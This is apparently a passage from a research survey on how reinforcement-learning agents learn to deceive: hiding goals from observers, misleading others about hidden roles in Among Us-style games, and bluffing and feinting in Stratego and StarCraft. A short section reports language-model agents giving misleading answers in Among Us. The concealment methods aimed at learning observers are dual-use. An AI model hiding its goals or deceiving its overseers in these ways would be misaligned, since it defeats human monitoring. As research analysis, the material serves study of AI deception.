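The researchers tested both models on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 maps of the video game Pac-Man. At intervals along each path, a goal-recognition algorithm estimated the probability of each goal. The deception score was the probability of the most likely decoy minus that of the real goal. It averaged −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model and −0.13 for a mildly irrational agent. A more irrational agent scored −0.009, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. All the averages were negative, so deception reduced the real goal's average lead over the most likely decoy but did not eliminate it.

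Liu and colleagues then showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, people did little better than chance at judging the destination, even with the honest agent. With three possible goals and three quarters of the path visible, they were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity model than about the honest agent, by less than three percentage points. The deceptive agents hid their destinations better when there were five possible goals. People also suspected the honest agent early on, presumably because of the warning, and an agent gains less by hiding its goal if observers already distrust honest paths.

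### Learning without a model of the environment

The ambiguity model chooses actions from Q-functions alone, so in principle it needs no map. But in the path-planning tests, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-functions by value iteration, which requires knowing where every action leads. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the method worked badly when agents had to learn the values by trial and error. (Their version of the action rule also takes the maximum entropy, where the 2021 paper prints a minimum although its text describes a maximum.)

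The problem arose because a separate learner trained for each goal and mostly explored the direct routes to it. An ambiguous path runs between those routes, through places that none of the learners had explored much. Their value estimates there were inaccurate, so the combined agent made moves that neither hid its goal nor brought it closer to the goal, and sometimes it never reached it.

Lewis and Miller's solution was to train the learners together while the agent followed its deceptive policy:

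1. Each learner proposes an action for its own goal.
2. The agent discards proposals that make too little progress towards the real goal and calculates the entropy of the observer's belief for the rest.
3. It picks one at random, favouring high entropy. The choice becomes less random as training goes on.
4. Every learner updates its values from the result, using its own reward.

The agent compares only one proposal per goal, so it can also handle continuous actions such as speeds and directions. On grids, its paths were 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained by trial and error. The agent hid its goal about as well as a version of the ambiguity model that knew the map.

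In a second test, a pirate moved towards the goal it rated most likely and tried to get there before the agent. It succeeded in 54.0% of trials against the new agent, 57.1% against the version with the map and 64.5% against the honest agent. Against the ambiguity model trained by trial and error, it succeeded in 79.5%, so that model did worse than the honest agent.

Some deceptive moves made capture more likely. A detour could lower the pirate's confidence in the real goal without changing its best guess, so the pirate kept heading toward that goal while the agent lost time. In other cases, the pirate mistook a decoy for the real goal, but the decoy lay on its way there. By Searcy and Nowicki's functional definition, neither case counts as deception, because the receiver's response did not benefit the sender. An agent that considers only the observer's belief can overlook this risk of capture,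 and Lewis and Miller suggest that it would also need to know where the pirate was.

### One policy for many environments

These agents had to train again for every new map. Fatemi and colleagues avoided this by describing the surroundings as a graph, with places as nodes and connections as edges. A graph neural network combines information about each node with information from its neighbours, so the same network can work on graphs of different shapes and sizes. The agent saw only nodes within a few steps, but for each one it received the distances to the real goal and the decoy, and the time left.

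The researchers rewarded the agent for reaching its goal and gave it a bonus for deceptive positions. For exaggeration, the bonus was the probability the observer assigned to the decoy minus the probability it assigned to the real goal. For ambiguity, a bonus based on the observer's probabilities made training difficult, so they rewarded the agent for staying about equally far from both goals. The agent lost its bonuses if it didn't reach its goal on time, and it couldn't collect the same bonus twice by circling.

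After training on six small grids, the largest 16 by 16, the policies worked on larger grids and in a simulated forest without further training. They were more deceptive when the time limit was looser. The agent took the shortest path when it had no time to spare, and made increasingly large detours when it had 30, 60 or 90 extra steps. But the observer was still a fixed formula based on the assumption that agents move efficiently.

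### Penalising information about the goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, had already shown how an agent could hide its goal without any model of the observer. Their agent maximises

E[reward] + βI

where I measures how much its actions reveal about its goal. With a positive β it learns to reveal the goal, and with a negative β it learns to hide it. To calculate I, let π_g(a | s) be the probability of an action when the goal is *g*, and π₀(a | s) the average of that probability over all goals. Then

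I = E[ Σ π_g(a | s) log₂ (π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) ]

where the sum runs over actions. Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If the agent always goes left for one and right for the other, each move in that state reveals 1 bit. If it goes left 75% of the time for one goal and 25% for the other, a move reveals 0.19 bits. If it behaves the same way for both, I is zero, and no observer can do better than chance from the actions, however long it has studied the agent.

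In one experiment, Strouse and colleagues put the goal in the top left or top right corner of a five-by-five grid. The agent trained to hide the goal went up as far as it could before turning, which didn't lengthen its path. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second one, which had to work out the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when it learned from an agent trained to reveal it. When it learned from an agent trained with neither incentive, its time was in between but closer to the time with the revealing agent, so hiding alone slowed it by less than 30%.

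In another game, the first agent could take a key that opened only one door, or hide its goal by going further for a master key that opened both. Without a penalty for revealing information about its goal, it always took the short route, and the second agent beat or tied it in nearly every episode. When Strouse and colleagues added the penalty, the first agent learned to fetch the master key from about half of the starting positions, and the second agent beat or tied it in well under half of the episodes.

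### An observer that keeps learning

In those experiments, only the observer was learning by the time the two met. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, let both sides adapt over 400 episodes. The agent crossed a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 cells with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network that had learned from shortest paths. In each episode:

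1. The observer saw the first 40 to 60% of the path and gave a probability for each goal.
2. After the agent had finished, the observer learned the real goal, saw the whole path and adjusted its network once.
3. The agent learned what probabilities the observer had given and could adjust its policy.

Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model hid its goal fairly well at first, because the observer had seen only direct paths. But its routes hardly changed, and the observer learned to recognise them. Lewis and Miller's method also became ineffective, and by the last episode the observer identified these agents' goals early in the path.

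A path that is ambiguous to a cost-based observer can still reveal the goal to an observer that has seen the agent take it before. Suppose an agent takes a northern route to one goal and a southern route to another, and both routes are equally efficient for either goal. A cost-based observer can't tell which goal the agent is heading for, but an observer that remembers where each route ended can. Strouse and colleagues' penalty measures this difference between routes, but the entropy in the ambiguity model doesn't. Cao and colleagues did not include that penalty in their comparison.

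In one test, an agent adjusted its policy after every episode to lower the probability that the observer assigned to its real goal. This helped, but the observer kept improving, so each adjustment was based on an outdated version of the observer and the agent fell further behind.

Cao and colleagues' remedy, deceptive meta planning, adds a slower kind of learning. The agent still adjusts its policy after each episode, with a penalty if the observer's probabilities for the possible goals are far from equal. After every two episodes, it also changes the starting point for these adjustments so that they reach a working policy faster. The observer gave this agent's real goal the lowest probability throughout the 400 episodes, though the agent's paths were slightly longer. Changing the starting point after every episode worked about as badly as having no slower learning, and waiting too long between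 changes also reduced the benefit. The paper shows the comparisons in graphs but gives no percentages for the improvement.

The proposed explanation is that the agent anticipates how the observer will learn. The proof relies on second-order terms, which describe how a change in the agent's path would alter the observer's next update. But the experiments used a first-order approximation to save computation, so the results don't establish that anticipation made the difference. The agent's paths also became much more varied, which alone would make it harder for the observer to link a route with a goal.

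The observer was a fairly weak opponent. It adjusted once per episode, based on the latest path, so it may have forgotten older routes that the agent could reuse. An observer retrained on all the earlier paths would be a harder test. The paper is also unclear about whether the real goal changed each episode or stayed the same for a whole run. If it stayed the same, the observer could eventually identify it without looking at the path.

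Cao and colleagues also repeated the pirate test with agents and observers from 50, 200 and 400 episodes into the experiment. The new method had the lowest capture rate each time. Learning slowed the loss of secrecy, but the capture rate still rose over the experiment for every method.

### Whether a goal can stay hidden

Theory suggests that a goal can stay hidden even from an observer who knows the agent's strategy. In *Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (Erturk and Xu, 2019), an agent must visit a randomly chosen point in a network, and an observer who sees the whole route tries to guess the goal. The agent can keep moving after reaching its goal, so the observer can't assume the route ends there.

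Suppose every point connects to every other. The agent visits N points in random order, and its goal is equally likely to be in any position among them. The observer's guess is right with probability 1/N. On average, the agent reaches its goal after w = (N + 1)/2 steps, so this probability is

1 / (2w − 1)

With an average delay of 10 steps, the observer guesses the goal correctly about 5% of the time. More data doesn't help the observer, because each new goal is independent of the old ones and can't be inferred from the route. But halving the observer's chances requires roughly doubling the delay. Erturk and Xu show that random disturbances, such as blocked roads, multiply the delay if the agent sticks to a route it fixed in advance, but add only a limited amount if the agent treats them as part of its own random movement.

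Random behaviour doesn't hide a goal if the agent still favours rewarding actions. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) examines a method that makes an agent's actions as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a minimum. The paper proves that an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, to recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

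In a simple case, the agent might choose the better of two actions 55% of the time. A few observations reveal almost nothing, but after 400 the observed share has a standard error of only 2.5 percentage points, so the preference begins to show. Chirra and colleagues therefore add an "anti-reward" that draws the agent towards worse paths, so that more data can strengthen a false conclusion. In their tests, this hid the reward better than earlier methods did, including from two observer algorithms designed to allow for deception. Those observers had to infer the reward from behaviour, whereas Cao and colleagues' observer learned the real goal after every episode and could correct its mistakes.

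### What hiding costs

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, report a much smaller loss of performance than the fourfold detours of the irrationality model. In a simulated network-defence problem, their agents misled observers that used inverse reinforcement learning and still earned at least 98% of the best possible reward. They tested three aims: making the observer draw any wrong conclusion, making it draw a particular wrong one, and making a false reward seem as plausible as the real one. For each aim, they derived a limit on how much reward the agent could lose, and the user can adjust that limit through a single setting.

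However, percentages of reward are hard to compare with path lengths. Liu and colleagues gave their agents 10,000 points for reaching the goal and took away one for each straight step. If the shortest path has 50 such steps, a path four times as long lowers the total from 9,950 to 9,800, ignoring any discount for later rewards, and the agent still keeps 98.5% of its reward. Lewis and Miller gave only 100 points for reaching the goal, so the same detour would lower the total from 50 to −100.

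## How agents learn to conceal targets, roles and pieces

Strouse and colleagues taught agents to hide a goal by penalising them for any information their actions gave away about it. Agents can also learn to conceal something an opponent doesn't know because they score less when the opponent works it out. The hidden information may be the location of a target, a player's role or the identity of a piece on a board. Opponents in these games act on what they infer, whereas the observer in deceptive path planning only watches.

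### Covering every landmark

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, set agents a task they called "physical deception". A team moves around a plane that has as many landmarks as team members. One landmark is the target. The team knows which one, but a lone adversary that also wants to reach it does not. Apart from scaling, the team's reward is

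R = d(adversary, target) − min d(agent, target)

where d is distance and the minimum is taken over the team. Only the team member closest to the target counts, so the others lose nothing by going elsewhere. If one agent heads for the target and the others wander about, the adversary can simply follow it. If there is an agent at every landmark, the adversary learns nothing from their positions, provided that the choice of who goes where doesn't depend on the target. The trained teams learned to spread out in this way.

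Whether they learned it depended on the training method. Each agent had a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect and guides the changes to the policy. In the standard method, the critic sees only what its own agent sees and does. Lowe and colleagues gave it the observations and actions of all the agents during training, although each policy still had to act on its own agent's observations. They then measured how often each side got close to the target:

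| Team's critic | Adversary's critic | Two landmarks: team / adversary | Four landmarks: team / adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all agents | Sees all agents | 94.4% / 39.2% | 81.5% / 28.3% |
| Sees all agents | Sees own agent | 92.2% / 16.4% | 69.6% / 19.8% |
| Sees own agent | Sees all agents | 68.9% / 59.0% | 35.7% / 32.1% |
| Sees own agent | Sees own agent | 74.7% / 38.6% | 18.4% / 35.8% |

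The figure of about 94% is how often the team reached the target, according to Lowe and colleagues' appendix, though they present it as the rate at which the team deceived the adversary by covering all the landmarks. The team could reach the target without deceiving anyone, so the adversary's success rate is a better measure of concealment. An adversary that picked a landmark at random and went all the way there would succeed 50% of the time with two landmarks and 25% with four. The better-trained adversary managed 39.2% and 28.3% against the better-trained team, so it gained little or nothing from watching. Concealment alone can't explain the 16.4%, because guessing would have done better. That adversary probably often failed to reach any landmark.

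The team's concealment was also partly tuned to one opponent. Against an ordinary team, an ordinary adversary spent an average of 4.25 time steps at the target, while an adversary trained as a set of several policies, each of which had to cope with varied opponents, spent 5.55. When the researchers trained the team in the same way, the second adversary's average fell to 4.44.

The team's reward depends on the adversary's position, not its beliefs, so by the deletion test this concealment is emergent. Another task in the same paper rewarded concealment directly. A speaker sent one of two messages to a listener, and both lost reward if an eavesdropper managed to reconstruct it. The speaker and listener shared a random key that the eavesdropper lacked. With the broader critics on both sides, the listener recovered the message 96.5% of the time and the eavesdropper 52.1%, barely better than chance.

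### Standing back from the target

*Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary* (Ghiya and Sycara, 2020) adapts the task for larger teams. Its agents share one set of network weights, exchange messages within the team and combine their observations into a fixed-size summary, so the same network can control any number of agents. However, the published results cover only teams of two and three, smaller than the largest team Lowe and colleagues tested.

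Agents trained from the start to keep the adversary away from the target did not learn any sensible behaviour. Ghiya and Sycara therefore first rewarded the team for covering all the landmarks, then gradually added a reward for the adversary's distance from the target. The adversary followed a fixed rule, moving towards whichever landmark had an agent closest to it.

The team learned to exploit this rule. The agent assigned to the target stopped a little short of it, so the agents at the other landmarks were closer to theirs and drew the adversary away. As the weight on the second reward rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the average number of times the adversary selected the target fell from 19.8 to 11.6 against two agents and from 11.3 to 8.5 against three. The number of time steps with good coverage of the landmarks also fell, from 38.5 to 14.4 for two agents and from 37.4 to 9.5 for three. At a weight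 of 0.5, training failed.

It is less clear that the adversary stayed further away. Against three agents, it spent an average of 1.2 time steps close to the target at both the lowest and the highest weight. Standing back from the target could also reveal it to an adversary that learns, because the target would be the only landmark without an agent right beside it.

Ghiya and Sycara call their second reward a "deception reward", but like the one in the original task, it depends only on the adversary's position. Standing back therefore emerged as the agents tried to keep the adversary away. The designers directly rewarded spreading out, which the earlier teams of agents had discovered for themselves.

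### A bonus for false beliefs about roles

In the landmark tasks, the adversary always knows who its opponents are. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) studies a game called *Rescue the General*, in which players have to work out who their opponents are. The main version has four blue players, one red and one green. The blue players know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red player has to find the general and shoot him. The green player only harvests trees. Players see only five or six tiles around them, and only red can see other players' roles, so blue players can't recognise their own teammates. Players can't send messages.

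Red gets 10 points if the general dies, loses 10 if blue rescues him and gets 5 if time runs out. In half of the training runs, red also received a bonus for actions that would mislead others about its role. To calculate it, red estimates how an observer would update its belief after seeing an action *a*:

ρ = π_red(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) P(z)

Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player with role *z* would take the action, *h* is what red thinks the observer believes red has seen, and P(z) is red's estimate of the probability the observer already assigns to role *z*. The sum runs over the three roles. By Bayes' rule, the action multiplies the observer's belief that the player is red by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action lowers that belief.

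Suppose a blue player knows only how many players have each role, so it gives any other player a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. If a red player would fire in a certain direction half the time, and green and blue players 5% of the time, ρ is 0.5 / 0.14, or about 3.6. Firing raises the blue player's suspicion from 0.2 to 0.71 and gives red a bonus of −1.27. If red instead walks to a tree, which green players would do half the time and red and blue players 10% of the time, ρ is 0.1 / 0.18. The blue player's suspicion falls to 0.11 and red gets a bonus of 0.59.

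If the observer is already certain that the player is red, ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero, so red has no incentive to keep pretending. Red also has no reason to avoid an incriminating action that the observer can't interpret. For example, shooting at the general may look harmless to a player who doesn't know the general is there.

Red has to estimate what others believe about it, so Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. During training, they could compare its estimates with the other agents' actual predictions. They used the network only to calculate the bonus and discarded it afterwards. The finished red player acted only on its own observations.

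### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without it. By the end, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when it had not. A blue player relying only on the number of players in each role would have assigned 0.659. The researchers conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing.

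The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval around 0.617 is ±0.08, so it includes 0.659 and overlaps the interval for the runs without the bonus. The averages are also geometric, so a few confident mistakes can lower them a lot.

Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. If every game had ended with either a rescue or the general's death, these scores would mean that red's share of wins rose from about 6% to about 14%. Blue learned more slowly against the deceptive red players but eventually did about as well as before.

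Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less useful to red than they had expected, or too difficult to learn from the game's rewards alone. The green player became increasingly misleading about its role, although it never received the bonus. The researchers suspect that red was imitating green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to look like something else to survive.

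### Hidden roles without a bonus

In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a game modelled on *Among Us*, without any reward for misleading others. Four crewmates collect fuel cells for their ship, while one impostor tries to stop them by freezing them with a short-range beam. A vote takes place every 200 time steps, or as soon as an active crewmate outside the beam's range sees the impostor use it. Voting lasts 25 time steps, during which players can see each other's votes and change their own. A player who gets at least half of the votes is out of the game.

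Every agent gains 4 points if its side wins and loses 4 if it doesn't. Crewmates also get small rewards for handling fuel, and the impostor gets a point for each crewmate it freezes. The same agent always plays the impostor, but the players' colours change at random, so crewmates can recognise it only by its behaviour.

In five of the ten training runs, the impostor usually won by freezing crewmates. The crewmates usually won in the other five, by voting the impostor out in three and by collecting fuel in two. Kopparapu and colleagues describe impostors that learned to freeze only isolated crewmates. This suppresses information, since an attack without witnesses doesn't trigger a vote. The strategy helped impostors win, and the reward made no reference to what the crewmates believed.

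Kopparapu and colleagues helped the crewmates identify the impostor by also training them to predict each player's role, using the true roles to correct their predictions. When the researchers removed this task, along with some extra information that the critics received in training, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs. An impostor has little reason to hide its role from agents that can't identify it.

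In the runs that the crewmates won, they learned to identify the impostor early in training. By the end of training, the crewmates' predictions were about equally accurate in all three kinds of run, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the impostor's improvement. That would be consistent with better concealment, but the researchers did not measure how often impostors avoided witnesses or compare that rate with chance.

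Their account of one episode also shows how voting can mislead. The impostor tried to freeze a nearby crewmate and missed, and the others, apparently unsure which of the two had fired, voted out the crewmate. The impostor then tried to freeze another crewmate and failed, and that crewmate voted steadily for the impostor. The impostor first voted for its accuser, then switched to a different crewmate who was wasting votes on a player already out of the game. The group voted out the impostor. It may have switched targets to exploit that crewmate's odd behaviour, but a single episode can't establish that training had favoured this tactic.

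The difference from *Rescue the General* may come from how quickly exposure harms the player. In *Hidden Agenda*, an attack that another player sees leads straight to a vote that can end the impostor's game. Aitchison and colleagues also designed a voting system for *Rescue the General*, but left it out because their agents never learned to use it well. A red player that gave itself away was therefore in danger only if blue players had learned to recognise it and shoot.

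Language-model agents bring habits from their earlier training to such games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* reports on 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely lied outright. They misled more under social pressure, but misleading more was not reliably linked to winning. The agents did not learn from one game to the next, so the results don't show what training to win would favour.

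### Why hidden pieces lead to bluffing

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which. One of the pieces is a flag, which the opponent has to capture. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both do if they are equally strong. One exception is that the Spy defeats the 10, the strongest piece, if the Spy attacks first. DeepMind (2022) pointed out that the chance to bluff makes the game more like poker than chess.

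Players send no separate messages, but their moves reveal information about their pieces. A piece that moves can't be a bomb or the flag, and one that crosses several squares at once must be a Scout. A capture also reveals the identity of the piece that made it.

A simplified encounter can explain why a player rewarded only for winning would bluff. Suppose a player has a piece that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the opponent doesn't know which. The player can use it to approach one of the opponent's pieces. If the opponent retreats, the approaching player gains 1. If the opponent fights, the approaching player gains 2 with a strong piece and loses 2 with a weak one. The opponent loses whatever the player gains, and neither gains or loses anything if the piece stays where it is.

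- If only strong pieces approach, the opponent should always retreat, and the player gains ½ on average.
- If weak pieces always approach too, the opponent should always fight, and the player gains nothing on average.
- If weak pieces approach a third of the time, the player gains ⅔ on average whether the opponent retreats or fights.

Occasional bluffing therefore works better than complete honesty or constant bluffing. It also makes strong pieces more valuable, because opponents who sometimes fight what may be a bluff will sometimes run into a strong piece. This strategy is the player's part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

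### How DeepNash learned to bluff

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system called DeepNash to approximate such an equilibrium. It learned only from games against itself and had no separate model of what the opponent's pieces might be.

In a game like this, ordinary self-play can swing back and forth between too much bluffing and too little. DeepNash's training method damps these swings by repeating three steps:

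1. It adjusts the rewards so that a player loses reward for choosing actions more often than a reference policy does, and gains when its opponent does so.
2. It trains on the adjusted game until the policy settles. Actions that do better than average become more probable, following an equation that evolutionary theorists use to describe how successful strategies spread in a population.
3. It makes the settled policy the new reference.

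In simple games, these steps provably lead to a Nash equilibrium. Stratego is so large that nobody could check how close DeepNash came.

Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs against human players. In one game, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's 8 as if the Scout were a 10. The opponent sent a Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. DeepNash also declined to capture a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In a different game, it had lost a 7 and an 8, but most of the opponent's strong pieces had been revealed while its own remained hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

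Training did not reward any of this behaviour directly, since the rewards depended on the result of the game and on adjustments that stabilised training. In the examples with the Scout and the 10, the opponent responded wrongly and DeepNash benefited. But Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" for convenience, as a human observer might. They chose these games to illustrate the system's abilities and don't report how often it bluffed or how often its bluffs worked.

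Bluffs are easier to count in poker, where a bet can be compared with the player's cards. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) found that an ordinary reinforcement learner and a program based on game theory both bluffed in a simplified version of the game. The reinforcement learner bluffed more cautiously, and its bluffs succeeded more often.

### Concealment against the best players

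In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this overstated its strength. Most serious players had left the site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses it might repeat. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

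Sokota and colleagues built a stronger system, Ataraxos. In 2025 it won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

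Ataraxos also learned from self-play, but it has a second network that estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it goes through these steps:

1. The second network generates possible sets of identities for those pieces, with likelier ones appearing more often.
2. For each move under consideration, the program plays the game forward from these positions, choosing the moves for both sides.
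3. It shifts probability towards the moves that led to better positions, then picks one at random according to the new probabilities.

The random choice keeps similar situations from always producing the same move. Ataraxos also varies its starting arrangements and leaves its flag without a full ring of bombs about a third of the time. During development, Sokota and colleagues found that if they reduced the randomness too quickly, the program stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

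Niemeijer's series is a harder test of a fixed strategy than most of the goal-hiding experiments, in which observers learned to recognise routes that hardly changed. A fixed strategy close to equilibrium can still be hard to exploit because it randomises its choices in the right proportions. But twenty games may have been too few to reveal subtler patterns.

Players who faced Ataraxos reported that its pieces were hard to identify from their movements. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. The players also praised its defence and long-term positioning, so its results don't show how much concealment helped. As with DeepNash, training rewarded winning and included extra terms to keep play varied and learning stable, but it never directly rewarded misleading an opponent.

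The paper, revised in 2026, also covers Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side in which good players take more risks and bluff more. The program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. Niemeijer, then ranked first, lost 26 to 21 with three draws to a version that chose its moves without looking ahead. He then lost 31 to 14 with five draws to the full system, even though it arranged its pieces by the same method, which he had already had 50 games to study.

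## How feints arise in competitive play

A player feints by appearing to start one move, drawing a response to it, and then making a different move. A boxer, for example, starts a punch to the head and hits the body once the opponent's guard goes up. Unlike a bluff in Stratego, which depends on a piece that the opponent can't identify, a feint can work when only the player's next move is hidden.

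### A game with one feint

Suppose an attacker can go direct or feint, and both attacks begin in the same way. The defender can commit early to stopping the attack that seems to be coming, or wait to see how it develops. The attacker's chances of winning are:

| | Defender commits early | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes direct | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Attacker feints | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If the attacker always goes direct and the defender knows this, the defender commits early and the attacker wins 30% of the time. Always feinting raises the win rate only to 40%, because the defender then waits.

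The attacker does better by mixing the two. If it feints with probability *f*, its chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.6*f* when the defender commits early and 0.7 − 0.3*f* when the defender waits. The defender will choose whichever is lower, so the attacker's best choice is to make them equal:

0.3 + 0.6f = 0.7 − 0.3f, so f = 4/9

If the defender commits early with probability *e*, a direct attack wins with probability 0.7 − 0.4*e* and a feint with probability 0.4 + 0.5*e*. At the Nash equilibrium, *e* is 1/3 and both win about 57% of the time. Direct attacks win this often because the threat of a feint makes the defender wait two thirds of the time.

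How often an attacker feints is a poor guide to how well its feints work. If a feint beat an early commitment every time instead of 90% of the time, the attacker would reduce its feints to 2/5 of attacks, and the defender would commit early less often.

The table lists only chances of winning, not what the defender believes. A learner rewarded for winning will feint more often if the defender commits early more than a third of the time, whether or not the learner has any representation of the defender. Such a feint is emergent by the deletion test.

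### Small feints and large ones

Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, let the attacker decide how much to invest in a feint. The attacker divides its resources between two targets, and the defender sees an imperfect signal of which target is getting more. Suppose only one target matters to the attacker. Let *x* be the share of resources it sends there, and p(x) the probability that the signal points there. The defender places *y₁* of its own resources at that target if the signal points there, and *y₀* if it doesn't. The attacker's payoff is

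x − [p(x)·y₁ + (1 − p(x))·y₀]

Moving a little more into the feint weakens the real attack by that amount, but also draws some of the defence away. It pays as long as

p′(x)·(y₁ − y₀) > 1

where p′(x) is how steeply the signal responds to a change in *x*.

When the signal is noisy, a small diversion makes the real target much harder to identify and a larger one adds little, so the attacker makes a small feint every time. When the signal is revealing, the defender can nearly always tell which target is getting more, so a small feint achieves almost nothing. The attacker then randomises between sending everything to the real target and putting more than half of its resources into the feint. Making a large feint every time would fail because the defender would guard the target receiving less.

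Hendricks and McAfee's main example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. The Allies invented an army that seemed to threaten Calais. Even after the invasion began, they dropped two bombs there for every one on Normandy, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais.

The attacker's signal remains informative even though the two sides' interests are directly opposed, whereas cheap talk between such opponents would not be. If the defender ignored the signal, feints would waste the attacker's resources, so the attacker would feint less. The signal would then become accurate enough for the defender to benefit from responding to it again.

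### How learners reach the mixture or circle around it

Ordinary self-play may never settle on the equilibrium. Suppose each side keeps switching to the best reply to the other's latest strategy. If the attacker uses a direct attack, the defender learns to commit early, so the attacker learns to feint. The defender then learns to wait, and the attacker goes back to attacking directly.

Small adjustments don't solve the problem. If both sides follow the gradient of their own chance of winning with step size α, the updates are

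Δf = 0.9α(e − 1/3)

Δe = −0.9α(f − 4/9)

These steps carry the two probabilities around the equilibrium, and each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + 0.81α²). With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 172 steps until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. An attacker that never feints can get stuck there, because it gets no experience of feints working.

*Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a method to counter this circling, using simple games such as rock-paper-scissors and the task where a team hides a target landmark. In the landmark task, an adversary trained in the ordinary way received less reward against a team trained with the new method.

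Evolving populations can also change tactics without becoming more sophisticated. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes "strategy chases" among digital organisms, in which populations explored strategies that differed in behaviour but were about equally complex.

In fictitious play, each side instead learns the best reply to its opponent's average play so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, here 4/9 and 1/3. But each side's latest strategy may still be a pure one, such as always feinting, so a player should use the average. According to the survey *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), neural fictitious self-play computes the best reply by reinforcement learning and the average strategy by imitation learning.

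DeepMind extended this idea for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main agents trained partly against themselves and partly against the frozen copies, most often those they found hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

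In a smaller version of the experiment, pure self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, almost as strong as the agent rated 1,540 that trained on a mixture of self-play and matches against past players. But the self-play agent won an average of only 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

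A mixture can also be spread over several agents. For AlphaStar's first matches against professionals, DeepMind drew agents from the league's equilibrium mixture without replacement, so an opponent didn't face the same agent twice (*AlphaStar*, 2019).

Having the right proportion of feints is not enough if their timing is predictable, or if the opponent's responses are. Suppose a defender counts past attacks and commits early unless more than 4/9 of them were feints. An attacker who knows this rule can feint whenever the defender is about to commit early and go direct whenever it is about to wait. Over time it still feints in 4/9 of attacks, but it now wins

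(4/9 × 0.9) + (5/9 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

of them, instead of 57%. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies how to exploit learners that rely on such counts, and contrasts this kind of deception, which first shapes expectations and then takes advantage of them, with one-off randomisation. It defines a "deception bonus" as the additional payoff that deceptive play can bring over non-deceptive play. The paper gives exact methods for small games, but proves that against a standard learner of this kind, even approximating the best possible payoff is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard).

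### Unpredictable and misleading movement

*Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* (Miller and Cliff, 1994) reviews how animals and simulated agents chase and escape one another. Fleeing animals generally run directly away from a distant predator and zigzag when it begins to catch up. Miller and Cliff call adaptively unpredictable behaviour "protean". In one study they cite, moths that tumbled erratically when attacked by bats escaped about 40% more often than moths that didn't.

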